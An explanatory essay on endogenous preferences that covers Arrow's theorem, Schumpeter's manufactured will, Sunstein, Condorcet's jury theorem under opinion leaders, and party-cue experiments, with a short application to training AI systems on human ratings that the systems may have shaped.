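# Preference endogeneity: using people's preferences in collective decisions and AI alignment when those preferences have been shaped

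## What it means for preferences to be endogenous, and why it matters for collective choice

Preferences are endogenous when they depend in part on the process, institutions or actors that ought to respond to them. For example, a government might follow public opinion on a tax after campaigning for that tax for a year, or a shop might stock what its customers ask for after advertising those goods to them. Similarly, a company might train an AI system on ratings from people whose daily conversations with the system have shaped what they want.

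### Preferences and the rules that combine them

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, describes preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are total because a person ranks options by everything they think relevant, including moral views and other people's interests. A resident who hates paying a tax may still prefer, on balance, that it pass because they think it is fair.

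Nobody can observe a person's preference ranking directly, so it has to be inferred from evidence. A stated preference is what a person says they want in a vote, survey or rating. A realised preference, which economists usually call a revealed preference, is what an observer infers from what the person did, such as buying, clicking or staying. Both kinds of evidence can mislead. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, describes an imaginary smart pantry that records what its owner eats. The owner takes Doritos whenever they are available, so the software infers a preference for them, though the owner may want to eat better and be giving in to habit. The chapter's other example is doctors, whose prescribing shifts over the day as they tire. A system that learned from all their decisions equally would treat the effects of tiredness as medical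 judgement. Hausman rejects the theory that identifies preferences with choices, partly because choices also depend on beliefs. If a traveller takes the left-hand road because she wrongly thinks it leads to the station, her choice doesn't show that she wants to go where it actually leads.

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. Suppose five residents of a town vote on whether drivers should pay a charge to enter the centre. Anna, Bilal and Carla rank the charge above leaving things as they are, and David and Ewa rank them the other way round. Under majority rule the charge wins by three votes to two. More generally, if each of *n* people ranks the options, the rule is a function *f* that takes the list of rankings (*R*₁, …, *R*ₙ) and returns a winner or, in some versions, a complete collective ranking.

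The modern theory of such rules starts from *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He asked whether any rule could produce a consistent collective ranking of three or more options while meeting a few modest conditions:

- The rule must work for every possible list of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree.
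- The collective order of two options may depend only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody may be a dictator, a person whose strict preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings meets all of these conditions. His framework takes each person's ranking as given, so it covers how to combine the rankings but not how they came about.

That omission matters when someone influences the voters. Suppose the owner of the town's car park talks to Carla before the vote and she changes sides. The charge now loses by three votes to two, though majority rule has worked as it did before. The owner is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, because a dictator gets his way even when everybody else disagrees, whereas the owner brought a majority to agree with him. An aggregation rule can therefore meet every condition that a theorist sets for combining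 preferences and still produce the outcome wanted by whoever shaped them. Comparing rules also becomes harder. If a public meeting before the vote changes people's rankings and a postal ballot does not, it is unclear which rankings should be used to choose between the two.

### What influence can change

Every preference has causes, and most of them are harmless to a vote. Anna may want quiet streets because she grew up in a village. Problems arise when a cause is connected to the decision, because someone with a stake in the result, or the institution that will act on it, helped shape the preference.

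Even then, it matters whether the influence changed a person's beliefs about what an option will do, what the person values, or only the answer they give. A little arithmetic shows how these changes differ even when they produce the same vote. Suppose Carla at first thinks there is a 70% chance that the charge will clear the traffic. Clear streets are worth 10 to her, on some private scale, and paying the charge costs her 5. Her expected gain is 0.7 × 10 − 5 = 2, so she favours it.

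Now the car park owner tells her that drivers in other towns paid and kept driving. She lowers her estimate of the chance of clear streets to 40%, so her expected gain becomes 0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1, and she votes against. Her beliefs have changed, but she wants clear streets as much as before.

Or he leaves her beliefs alone and persuades her, over some months, that a quiet town centre is lifeless. Clear streets are now worth 6 to her. The sum is 0.7 × 6 − 5 = −0.8, and she again votes against, this time because her values have changed.

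He might instead be her employer, in a town that votes by show of hands. Carla's expected gain is still 2, and she would support the charge in a polling booth, but she raises her hand against it because her employer is watching. The economist Timur Kuran's *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) is about this gap between what people want and what they will say in front of others.

The town council gets the same tally in each case but ought to respond differently. A disputed belief concerns a matter of fact, so the council can publish traffic figures from towns that already have a charge, or run the charge for six months and vote again. If the owner turns out to be right about drivers, his influence made the vote better informed, and the council has nothing to undo.

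If the owner has changed Carla's values, she can accept all the traffic figures and still vote no. Someone then has to judge whether the way the owner persuaded her is a reason to discount her preference, and people who agree on all the facts may disagree about that. The same sort of judgement is needed for adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get.

Pressure that changes only Carla's answer, and not her wishes, is the simplest to remedy, because the council can hold a secret ballot. The council only has to find out what she wants. It doesn't need to teach her anything or ask whether her wishes are really hers.

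A council that mistakes a change of values for ignorance will lecture people who already know the facts, and one that mistakes fear of an employer for a change of values will carry out the employer's wishes as if they were the town's. But these causes are often hard to tell apart because real cases combine them. Carla may start to doubt the traffic forecast because people she likes doubt it, and someone who speaks against the charge in public for long enough may come to believe what they say. Ordinary polls also don't record numbers like Carla's 70% and 10. When support for a policy shifts after a party leader endorses it, a pollster can't tell from the shift alone whether voters learned something, changed what they want, or are only saying what is expected of them.

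### Schumpeter's manufactured will

The worry that politics produces the opinions it is supposed to follow is older than Arrow's theorem. The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave it its best-known form in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). The chapter *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* attacks the view that in a democracy the people decide issues by electing representatives to carry out their will. Schumpeter argued that the citizens' will must first exist if it is to deserve respect as a political factor. Citizens must know definitely what they want, and must have worked it out independently of pressure groups and propaganda. Wishes that others impose on the electorate, he wrote, "obviously do not qualify for ultimate data of the democratic process".

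Schumpeter thought that people meet this condition quite well in matters close to home. Shoppers learn from bad purchases, and he rejected the claim that housewives are easy to fool about food. People's preferences gradually become less definite on matters further from daily life, though a grocer can still hold a defensible view on street cleaning. Voters also react promptly to national measures that affect their own money, such as tariffs, although Schumpeter thought them bad and even corrupt judges of such measures. On most other national and international questions, citizens have no task to perform and feel no direct responsibility for the result. Schumpeter said they put less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. Even a lawyer who tests every line of a brief reads the political claims in his newspaper without that care.

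This leaves room for politicians, economic interests and idealists to shape the popular will and, "within very wide limits", to create it. Schumpeter compared their methods to advertising, which relies on repeated assertion, pleasant and unpleasant associations, and the omission of awkward facts. But a picture of a pretty girl cannot keep up the sales of a bad cigarette forever, because smokers try the cigarette. The public cannot try out a great political decision at leisure and at moderate cost, and its effects are harder to judge even afterwards. Schumpeter concluded that, to the extent that groups manufacture opinion in this way, the popular will is a product of politics rather than the force that drives it.

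Schumpeter granted the obvious reply that all wants have causes. He wrote that shoemakers' campaigns may have helped create the desire for shoes, but that the desire is now genuine and long experience has cleared it of much of its original irrationality. In a footnote he added that genuine wishes are themselves the result of past influences, including propaganda, and that the line between a genuine and a manufactured will is hard to draw and does not suit every purpose. This concession weakens any attempt to dismiss a preference merely by naming who caused it. Much then seems to depend on whether people have had the chance to test the want against experience, and on many political questions they have not, whoever influenced them.

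The evidence in the chapter is thin by present standards. Schumpeter drew on the psychology of crowds, whose factual basis he admitted was narrow, on what economists were learning about consumers, and on his own observation of politics. He had no measurements of how many people a given campaign influences, or how much their opinions change, so "within very wide limits" is an unquantified judgement. He also did not separate two kinds of influence that are distinct in the case of Carla. Selective information affects beliefs, whereas the attempt to twist the wishes from which people start is aimed at values. His conclusion did not require him to say which has more effect. He accepted that there are limits, citing Lincoln on the impossibility of fooling all the people all the time, but replied that history consists of short-run situations, one of which may change the course of events permanently.

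### Sunstein on law and existing preferences

Schumpeter's manufacturers of opinion shape preferences on purpose, but the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that the law and the options people already have can shape preferences without anyone intending it. He took up the question in *Republicanism and the Preference Problem* (1990) and set out the general case in "Preferences and Politics" (1991). "Preferences and Politics" argues against subjective welfarism, the view that government should satisfy people's current preferences without second-guessing them. Sunstein replied that legal rules, available opportunities and social norms have already helped to form those preferences, so a government does not avoid influencing what its citizens want by following them.

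He described three situations in which a democracy may properly depart from existing private preferences. Citizens may hold a considered collective judgement that differs from their choices as consumers, as when people who mostly watch light entertainment vote to fund serious broadcasting. They may have adapted their wants to unjust conditions or to an unduly narrow range of opportunities. Or a person's choices may each seem worthwhile but together do harm over a lifetime, as with doses of an addictive drug. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, a chapter that discusses a 1993 version of the argument, notes that if one accepts it, public action can no longer draw its authority purely from its relation to privately held preferences.

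In *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, Sunstein (2017) attributes the public's dislike of incentives to drive less partly to status quo bias, the tendency to favour whatever is already in place, and the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one has it. He argues that environmental preferences depend on the available opportunities, shifting social norms and past consumption. Suppose that the council in Carla's town built wide roads forty years ago and never ran a bus line. Many residents will now want to drive. If the council cites this preference as its reason for rejecting the charge, it is relying on a preference that its own roads helped create.

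This gives the council a reason to doubt its poll but doesn't settle which policy it should choose. After ten years of the charge, residents might well have sold their second cars and come to like the quiet. The charge would then have shaped their support as much as the roads have shaped their present opposition. Each policy could end up popular with the people who had lived under it. Economists and philosophers have not agreed on how to judge policies in such cases. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026), an article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, addresses the same difficulty for assessments of large-scale interventions.

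### Training AI systems on human comparisons

Developers of AI systems also work from collected preferences. One common procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model writes two answers to the same request and a human annotator marks the better one. From many such comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score, *r*. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers answer *y* to answer *z* at 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Because the reward model combines the judgments of annotators who disagree into a single score for each answer, it is part of an aggregation rule. The procedure takes their comparisons as given,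 much as Arrow took rankings. *Aggregation* lists several reasons for caution even before the system reaches the public: annotators tire, their answers can vary with their mood or with the examples they have just seen, and some may answer strategically. After release, the system itself becomes another influence. People who rate its answers may have spent months asking it about medicine, politics or their own lives, and it may have changed what they believe, what they value or what they are prepared to say. If the developer trains the next version on their ratings without accounting for this influence, it treats the effects of the old version as independent evidence of what people want.

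## Settling what a count of preferences is supposed to show

Suppose a council reports that 65% of residents support its plan. Whether that figure justifies the plan depends on why the residents' preferences should decide the matter at all. There are four common reasons:

- Satisfying people's preferences makes them better off.
- Many people's judgements, taken together, are good evidence of the right answer.
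- Each person has a claim to an equal say in decisions that bind everyone.
- People's endorsement makes a decision legitimate, meaning that it gives the decision-maker the right to go ahead.

If nobody with a stake in the result has influenced the residents, all four reasons usually support doing what the majority wants, so the council rarely has to choose among them. Once someone has shaped the residents' preferences, the reasons can support different decisions.

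### Preferences as a measure of welfare

Economists have traditionally treated people as better off when they get what they prefer. The simplest score based on this view is the share of the public whose preferred policy the government enacts.

Suppose 60% of the public want policy A and 40% want policy B. Enacting A would satisfy 60%. But if the government first ran a campaign that persuaded 25% of the public to switch from A to B, enacting B would satisfy 65%. A government that judged itself by the share of people it satisfied would have a reason to run the campaign and then enact the policy that most people originally opposed.

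The reasoning is circular because the government can change the preferences it uses to measure its success. A beats B by 60 to 40 under the original preferences, and B beats A by 65 to 35 under the new ones. Neither set supports the claim that 65 is an improvement on 60, because the two figures come from different sets.

The score has no bias towards B in particular. If the campaign had instead moved 25% of the public from B to A, enacting A would have satisfied 85%. A government can reach the maximum of 100% with either policy by persuading everybody. So whenever persuading people is easier than finding a better policy, a government that wants a high score has reason to persuade.

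Counting only the preferences people had before the campaign removes the government's incentive, but it also ignores anything people learned from the campaign. The 25% may have switched because the campaign showed them that policy A would flood their homes, in which case their earlier preferences are a worse guide to their welfare. Sunstein's argument also implies that those earlier preferences were shaped by law and existing opportunities. Counting only the later preferences takes learning into account, but it rewards whoever campaigned last.

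A more cautious approach is to compare the policies using people's preferences from both before and after the campaign, and trust the result only where the two sets agree. If the campaign had moved 5% of the public, A would have won 60 to 40 before it and 55 to 45 after it, and the government could enact A without deciding which set to use. In the original example the two sets disagree, so the count alone cannot settle which policy is better for people.

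More of the welfare argument holds up if satisfaction is only a sign of welfare. On this view, people usually know which policies will suit them, so their preferences are evidence of what is good for them. Campaigns make this evidence more reliable when they inform people accurately and less reliable when they mislead them. The government can also check by running a trial and asking people how they have fared, although people who have adapted to a policy may say they like it regardless of how it has affected them. Because overall preferences also include moral views, a count of them measures something broader than the voters' own welfare, even if nobody has influenced those preferences.

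### Preferences as evidence of the right answer

Sometimes a vote is meant to establish a fact. A jury has to decide whether the defendant committed the crime, and a town may want to know whether a road charge will reduce congestion. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet gave a mathematical argument for trusting majorities on such questions. His jury theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters choose independently, and each has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

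Independence here means that learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. The votes are then like tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the truth, and over many tosses the more likely side usually comes up more often. If each of 101 voters is right with probability *p*, the probability of a correct majority is the sum, over every *h* from 51 to 101, of C(101, *h*) *p*^*h* (1 − *p*)^(101−*h*), where C(101, *h*) is the number of ways to pick which *h* voters are right. When *p* is 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

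Now suppose that 51 of the 101 voters copy one source, such as a newspaper, that is also right 55% of the time. They form a majority, so the result always follows the newspaper and is right 55% of the time. Each voter is as accurate as before, but having many of them no longer improves the result. Even far fewer copiers make the majority much less accurate. It is right about 73% of the time with 11 copiers and about 58% of the time with 21.

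If the newspaper were right 90% of the time, 51 copiers would raise the figure from 84% to 90%, so copying a good source can improve the decision. But the vote would then add nothing to what the newspaper had already printed, and the town could have saved the cost of holding it.

#### Common causes

Votes can lose their independence even when no voter influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and the noise or heat in a room among the common causes that make voters right or wrong together. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another but leaves these causes in place. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors typically see the same evidence, so adding jurors does not help if that evidence is misleading.

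For this reason, few specialists now defend the claim that very large crowds are infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call independence "notoriously violated" and prove, under weaker conditions, that large crowds are fallible but more reliable than small groups. An influence that reaches everybody, such as a national campaign, is another common cause, and it limits how reliable the majority can be, however many people vote.

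#### Estlund's reply on opinion leaders

The philosopher David Estlund (1994) argued in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that opinion leaders, such as parties and the national press, don't by themselves rule out the independence the jury theorem requires, as its critics had often assumed. The theorem requires voters to be independent of one another in being right, but not independent of the leader.

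Estlund gave an example with a leader who is right 80% of the time and two voters who are each right 60% of the time. Each voter agrees with the leader in 60% of cases, which is more often than by chance. All three are right in 26% of cases, and both voters are right while the leader is wrong in another 10%. So both voters are right in 36% of cases, which is 0.6 × 0.6, as independence requires. He compared this with a case in which the same voters pay the leader no special attention and are right only 55% of the time. Deference has made each voter more accurate, yet whether one voter is right remains independent of whether the other is.

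According to Estlund, complete deference to a leader destroys independence unless the leader is always right or always wrong. With a fallible leader, partial deference usually destroys it too if it is blind, meaning that voters are no better than chance at picking when to agree. Independence can survive if voters know something about when to trust the leader. Estlund imagined a reader who agrees with the editorials of the *New York Times* in seven cases out of ten. If the paper is right 70% of the time and the reader picks those cases at random, the reader is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. A second reader who agrees just as often, but recognises the paper's blind spots or the commercial pressures on it, might do better. Estlund's rule applies to leaders and voters who do at least as well as chance. It says that deference does not itself break independence as long as voters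 are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. The second reader would therefore have to be right at least 70% of the time.

Estlund left open whether real voters behave like this, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that large electorates do. In his example, the leader is right 80% of the time, and each voter is right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right and 50% of the time when the leader is wrong. Two voters can offset this shared influence through the pattern of their disagreements and remain independent, but a large group cannot do this. If *n* voters are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the variance of the number of correct votes (a measure of how much it fluctuates) is 0.6 × 0.4 × *n*, or 0.24*n*. The leader's influence alone contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.125*n*)², or 0.0025*n*². This cannot exceed the total, so *n* can be at most 96. Estlund suggested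 that 10,000 voters in 20 factions, each with its own leader, might still count as at least 9,980 independent voters. With the figures from his example, the voters in a faction of 500 could not all be independent.

His main point still holds in a weaker form, because a majority can be reliable without strict independence. Suppose a very large electorate has the same rates as in the example and no other common causes. When the leader is right, 62.5% of voters are right, so the majority is right too. When the leader is wrong, the voters split evenly and the result is a toss-up. The majority is therefore right 80% + 10% = 90% of the time, more often than the leader and much more often than any single voter. If voters were right even slightly more than half the time when the leader was wrong, a large enough electorate would almost always choose correctly.

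So it matters how often followers are right when their leader is wrong. Even a little blind copying can bring this below one half. Suppose voters who are right 55% of the time on their own each copy the leader at random with probability *r*. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.55 × (1 − *r*), which stays above one half only if *r* is below about 9%. If *r* is higher, the majority of a large electorate will almost certainly be wrong whenever the leader is.

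Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, used this threshold to show that a more accurate leader can produce a less accurate vote. They compared a leader who is right 80% of the time, whom each voter copies with probability 0.2, with a leader who is right 60% of the time, whom each voter copies with probability 0.05. With the first leader, a large electorate is right only as often as the leader is, 80% of the time, but with the second it is almost certain to choose correctly. This can happen even when each voter acts sensibly. A voter who knows that a leader's judgement is more accurate than her own does well to follow it, but if everyone does so, the vote counts one opinion many times. The comparison overstates the second leader's advantage, because the electorate is almost certain to be right only if the voters share no other source of error. It also assumes that people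 trust leaders in proportion to their accuracy, but people who campaign for a living have every reason to seek more trust than their accuracy warrants.

Such dependence is hard to see in the votes themselves. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) shows that if the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability that a voter copies the leader. At the 9% threshold, the correlation is about 0.008, too small to notice by comparing pairs of voters. Karge notes that people already cite the jury theorem when they debate whether stakeholders or experts should decide how to align AI systems, so even such weak dependence could matter there.

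Unusually high agreement can be a sign of shared errors. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers would disagree. In a panel of 20 that are each right 90% of the time, at least two would take each side about 61% of the time. If a real panel splits much less often than independent advisers would, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, its members probably share their errors. The same reasoning applies to a town where 90% of residents give the same answer to a hard question, but an observer who doesn't know how hard the question is can't draw a firm conclusion from their agreement.

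#### Whether there is an answer to find

All these calculations assume that one option is correct whatever the voters think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every jury theorem requires the facts that make an answer correct to be independent of who votes, how they deliberate and how their votes are combined. The question of whether a road charge will clear the traffic meets this condition, but the question of whether a quiet town centre is worth paying for may not, depending on one's view of moral and political truth. If the "correct" policy is the one that most people will want on polling day, the condition fails, because a campaign before the vote can change which policy is correct as well as how people vote.

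A halfway case is a vote meant to discover which option serves more people's interests. Miller (1994) discusses a variant of the jury theorem in which group members' interests can conflict. Suppose 60% of residents would gain from policy A and 40% from policy B, and each resident recognises their own interest 55% of the time. A's expected share of the vote is then 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 45% = 51%. If a campaign confuses the people who would gain from A, so that they do no better than chance, that share falls to 48%. The campaign hasn't changed anyone's interests, and it has changed the votes of only one in twenty of A's beneficiaries, but a large electorate would now probably choose the policy that serves fewer people.

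### Preferences as each person's equal say

A third reason for counting preferences is that the decision binds everyone, so everyone should have the same share in making it. This reason doesn't require voters to be well informed or their preferences to be free of influence. A resident who votes for a foolish policy uses her share as fully as one who votes for a wise policy, and a resident whose mind was changed by a canvasser still has a vote equal to the canvasser's.

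But people with equal votes can have very unequal control over the result. Suppose 101 residents vote on the road charge and each is equally likely to vote either way. Any one resident's vote decides the result only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. Now suppose 11 of the residents always vote as a local columnist recommends, and the columnist lives elsewhere and has no vote. The rules are the same and every vote still counts equally, but the columnist's recommendation decides the result about 75% of the time. The chance that any one of the other 90 residents has a deciding vote falls to about 4%.

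This arguably doesn't breach equality. The 11 residents can stop following the columnist whenever they like, and following her is one way to use a vote. Any public discussion makes some people more influential than others, since some know more about traffic or explain it better. To equalise influence, the town would have to silence its best speakers or stop residents from listening to them. That would treat people less equally than letting them follow the columnist, because it would deny them the choice of whom to believe.

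The opposing argument is that if each resident has one vote so that nobody has more control over the common rules than anyone else, it seems arbitrary to care about control through the ballot and ignore control through the newspaper. Letting a rich resident buy ten extra votes would plainly breach equality, so the other residents may reasonably ask why he is allowed to buy the town's only newspaper and use it to sway ten votes.

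The two cases do differ, because the owner of a newspaper has to persuade voters and the owner of ten votes does not. How much this matters depends on what the persuasion involves. Readers keep control of their votes if they can hear the other side and weigh what he tells them, but they have much less chance to disagree with him if he owns their only source of news about the charge.

Equal opportunity for influence is a principle between these positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a democratic right of this kind as a possible reason to include voters even when someone has proved them incompetent. Applied to persuasion, the principle allows unequal influence that comes from better arguments, but not unequal access to an audience. A resident with a sound case against the charge should be able to get a hearing comparable to the car park owner's. By this standard, the columnist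 breaches equality if she has the only column in town and nobody can reply, but probably not if anyone can start a rival newsletter. The standard is demanding, because money and fame give people audiences almost everywhere, and it doesn't specify how much inequality of access is too much.

None of these positions supports taking votes away from people because someone influenced them. If the council ignored the columnist's 11 readers, it would deny them any say because somebody else had too much. It would also need an official to decide who had been misled. Estlund later raised a similar difficulty for proposals to let only competent citizens rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that nobody can identify the competent beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object. A council that cares about an equal say should therefore count every vote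 and address the unequal access directly, for example by giving opponents space to reply.

### Preferences as endorsement

Governments also cite public support as permission. A council that says "65% of you backed this" is claiming the right to act, whether or not it also claims that the plan will work. Support gives permission only if people could have withheld it, so it is troubling when the party that needs the support has also produced it.

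Residents' endorsement is a check on the council's proposals only if they endorse acceptable ones more often than unacceptable ones. Suppose half of the proposals are acceptable, meaning that residents could accept them after careful thought. If residents endorse 90% of acceptable proposals and 30% of unacceptable ones, an endorsement raises the probability that a proposal is acceptable from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the council runs campaigns so effective that residents endorse 95% of its proposals, whether or not they are acceptable. The council wins more votes than before, but an endorsement leaves the probability at 50%, so it is no longer evidence that the proposal is acceptable.

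This version treats endorsement as a sign that a proposal is acceptable. Some people think endorsement works more like consent, which can authorise an act whether or not the act is wise. A patient who agrees to an operation authorises it even though the surgeon recommended it and she would not have thought of it herself. So endorsement does not automatically fail when the party seeking it has helped to bring it about. Otherwise, no government could explain a policy to voters and then claim their support.

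The surgeon's recommendation is compatible with consent because the patient can refuse, can ask another doctor, and can rely on the surgeon not to lie to her. If the surgeon hid a safer treatment, the patient's signature would not amount to permission. Similarly, residents who heard the plan's opponents, had the facts and could have voted it down have given it a kind of permission, even if the council's leaflets changed their minds. Philosophers have proposed more exact tests for identifying preferences that come from the wrong sort of influence.

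If political influence generally runs from leaders to followers, the difficulty extends far beyond the occasional unfair campaign. The economist Randall Holcombe argues in *Following Their Leaders* that people mostly acquire their policy preferences from the political elites on their own side. A review published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares this to supporting a football team. People first identify with a side, then learn what that side believes. Since a single vote almost never changes a result, a voter loses little by adopting those beliefs without examining them. If most people form their views this way, the approval a party leader cites from her supporters partly reflects her own opinion.

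The review gives examples from recent protests but no measurements of how often people follow leaders in this way, and the reviewer expects the book to inspire deeper empirical research. He also concludes that market decisions are better than decisions by vote, but that needs further argument, because sellers shape preferences too. His other conclusion, that constitutional limits on government matter, follows more easily, because public support can't be the only restraint on a government that can produce support for its own measures.

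Endorsement also comes in degrees and can lapse. A council that ran a one-sided campaign may still gain real support later if residents continue to back the plan after opponents have had a chance to make their case, and if the council could lose a second vote. Adaptation may still inflate that support, but residents now have their own experience of the plan, so the council no longer controls everything that influences their answer.

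### Choosing among the reasons

Suppose the 101 residents reject the road charge by 53 votes to 48, and the majority includes the 11 who follow the columnist without further thought. If the council held the vote to learn whether the charge would clear the traffic, it should count those 11 votes as roughly one opinion, which makes the tally 48 to 43 in favour of the charge. If it held the vote to give each resident an equal say, the charge has lost by 53 to 48, whatever the council thinks of the columnist. If the council was concerned with welfare, it would need to know how the 11 would fare under the charge, and their votes are poor evidence of that. If it wanted the residents' permission to reject the charge, it would have to consider whether it had been paying the columnist.

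So the council has to decide what the vote is for before it can say who won, and it should decide before it sees the result. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever purpose supports the outcome it wanted. If the vote has more than one purpose, the council also has to say which prevails when they conflict. A council might ask experts about the traffic and use the ballot only to ask whether residents want to pay.

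Developers of AI systems face the same choice when they collect ratings. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that standard methods confuse people's judgements about a particular standard with their preferences all things considered. An annotator who marks one answer as more accurate gives evidence about a fact, and the developer should worry if a thousand annotators checked the answers against the same chatbot. An annotator who marks the answer she would rather receive says what she wants, and the developer has to ask whether getting it will do her any good. If the developer presents the ratings as public approval of the system's behaviour, it also has to show that the public could have refused.

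Two further decisions depend on what the count is supposed to show. The first is whether the question has an answer that voters could get wrong, because better information can correct the count only if it does. The second is whether to use people's preferences from before or after they were influenced. For a question of fact, the later preferences are better if people have learned something true. For a question of welfare, neither set automatically takes priority. If the count is meant to give people an equal say, it should use the preferences they hold when they vote, and if it is meant to establish their permission, it should use the preferences they hold while they can still say no.

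## Measuring how far parties and media shape preferences

People who vote for a party usually agree with many of its policies. They may have adopted those policies from the party, they may have picked a party they already agreed with, or the party may have chosen its policies to please them. An ordinary poll can give the same figures in each case. Researchers therefore look for occasions when a party, a broadcaster or a website changes something, and check whose opinions shift afterward.

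Voters also have some influence on politicians, and evidence that parties and media shape opinion has to be read with that in mind. *The impact of public opinion on voting and policymaking* (Ahrens 2024) reviews studies which find that parties and governments tend to move in the same direction as public opinion. Most establish only a correlation, which could also arise if parties were moving the public. But some compare the timing and find that opinion often shifts before policy does, and not the other way round.

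### Changed minds or changed parties

In *Endogenous Preferences and the Study of Institutions*, Gerber and Jackson (1993) studied two periods when the American parties changed their positions, 1956 to 1964 on civil rights and 1968 to 1972 on the Vietnam War. In both periods, the relationship between people's party and their views on the issue also changed. They explained this with a Bayesian model, in which people revise their preferences as they receive new information, and argued that elections partly shape preferences.

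The timing fits their account, but the relationship between party and opinion can change without anybody changing their mind about the policy. Suppose a town has two parties with 100 supporters each, and 50 in each favour a road charge. One party then comes out against the charge, and a year later only 30 of its 100 supporters favour it. If 20 supporters changed their minds, support across the town has fallen from 100 people to 80. If instead 20 supporters who favoured the charge moved to the other party and 20 opponents of the charge moved the other way, support across the town is still 100.

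A panel survey can separate these possibilities because it interviews the same people more than once. Suppose a leader comes out in favour of a policy. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be a person's support for the policy before and after the leader's position becomes widely known, and let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be how much the person likes the leader at those times. The researcher estimates two equations:

*P*₂ = *a* + *bP*₁ + *cL*₁

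*L*₂ = *d* + *eL*₁ + *fP*₁

If *c* is positive, people who already liked the leader moved towards the policy, compared with people who began with the same view of it but liked the leader less, as one would expect if voters follow leaders. If *f* is positive, people who already favoured the policy warmed to the leader, as one would expect if voters choose leaders they agree with. Both *c* and *f* can be positive at once.

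In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz compared surveys from before and after campaigns, wars, disasters and economic upheavals. He found that voters judged politicians on their performance, but rarely switched to the politician whose position on a policy issue was closest to theirs, even when that issue became prominent. More often, they first picked a politician and then adopted that politician's views.

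A weakness of Lenz's test is that people answer policy questions less consistently than they name their party. Ahrens describes the political scientist John Zaller's theory that people answer such questions from whatever considerations come to mind. If *P*₁ is a noisy measure of what somebody wanted, the estimate of *f* will usually be too small, and the panel will understate how often people choose leaders for their policies. How often they do this also seems to depend on the issue. *Policy basis of group sentiments* cites Goren and Chapp (2017), who found that views on culture-war issues can cause people to identify with a party.

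### Experiments that change the party label

A survey experiment avoids the problem that people may choose a party because they already agree with it. The researcher describes the same policy to everyone but randomly varies which party is said to support it. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the party label.

*Party Over Policy*, a 2003 paper by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, describes four such experiments on American students. For the first, Cohen recruited 48 liberals and 31 conservatives with strong feelings about welfare. Each read a made-up newspaper report on a welfare policy. The generous version of the policy paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and provided full medical insurance and $2,000 in food stamps. The stringent version paid $250 a month, with partial insurance and no food stamps.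 The report also said that 95% of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported the policy, along with 10% of the other's.

On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals gave the policy an average of 5.46 when told that Democrats supported it and 3.15 when told that Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 with Democratic support. Cohen detected no direct effect of how generous the policy was. But after excluding seven students, he had about nine people for each combination of ideology, policy and party label, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

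In his next experiment, with 54 liberals, some groups saw no party label. They rated the generous policy 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31, so they had noticed what the generous policy offered. Students who saw labels showed the reverse preference, rating a stringent policy backed by Democrats 5.00 and a generous one backed by Republicans 3.20. A third experiment found a similar reversal among 31 conservatives, even though they saw both policies side by side.

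Cohen's fourth experiment suggests that these students kept reading after they saw the label. He described a job-training programme to 49 liberals and told some of them that Democrats opposed it. Those students remembered as many details as the others and wrote down as many thoughts, but they described the programme differently. For example, they were more likely to mention menial work or low pay, while students who saw no label mentioned effective training. The party's position had changed what they believed the programme was. Clearer information about the programme might therefore have undone part of the influence.

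The students also misjudged what had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated the influence of the proposal's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, and that of the typical Democrat's or Republican's views at only 3.25. A council therefore can't measure a party's influence on its residents simply by asking them.

Cohen's figures are a poor estimate of how large such effects are among the general public. He selected students for their strong partisanship, measured their views within minutes, and gave them quotations from politicians along with the label. When he repeated the test on 29 liberals without the quotations, news of Democratic opposition lowered support for the generous policy from 5.20 to 4.07. That drop is still large, but smaller than the drop from 4.75 to 3.20 among students who had also read the quotations.

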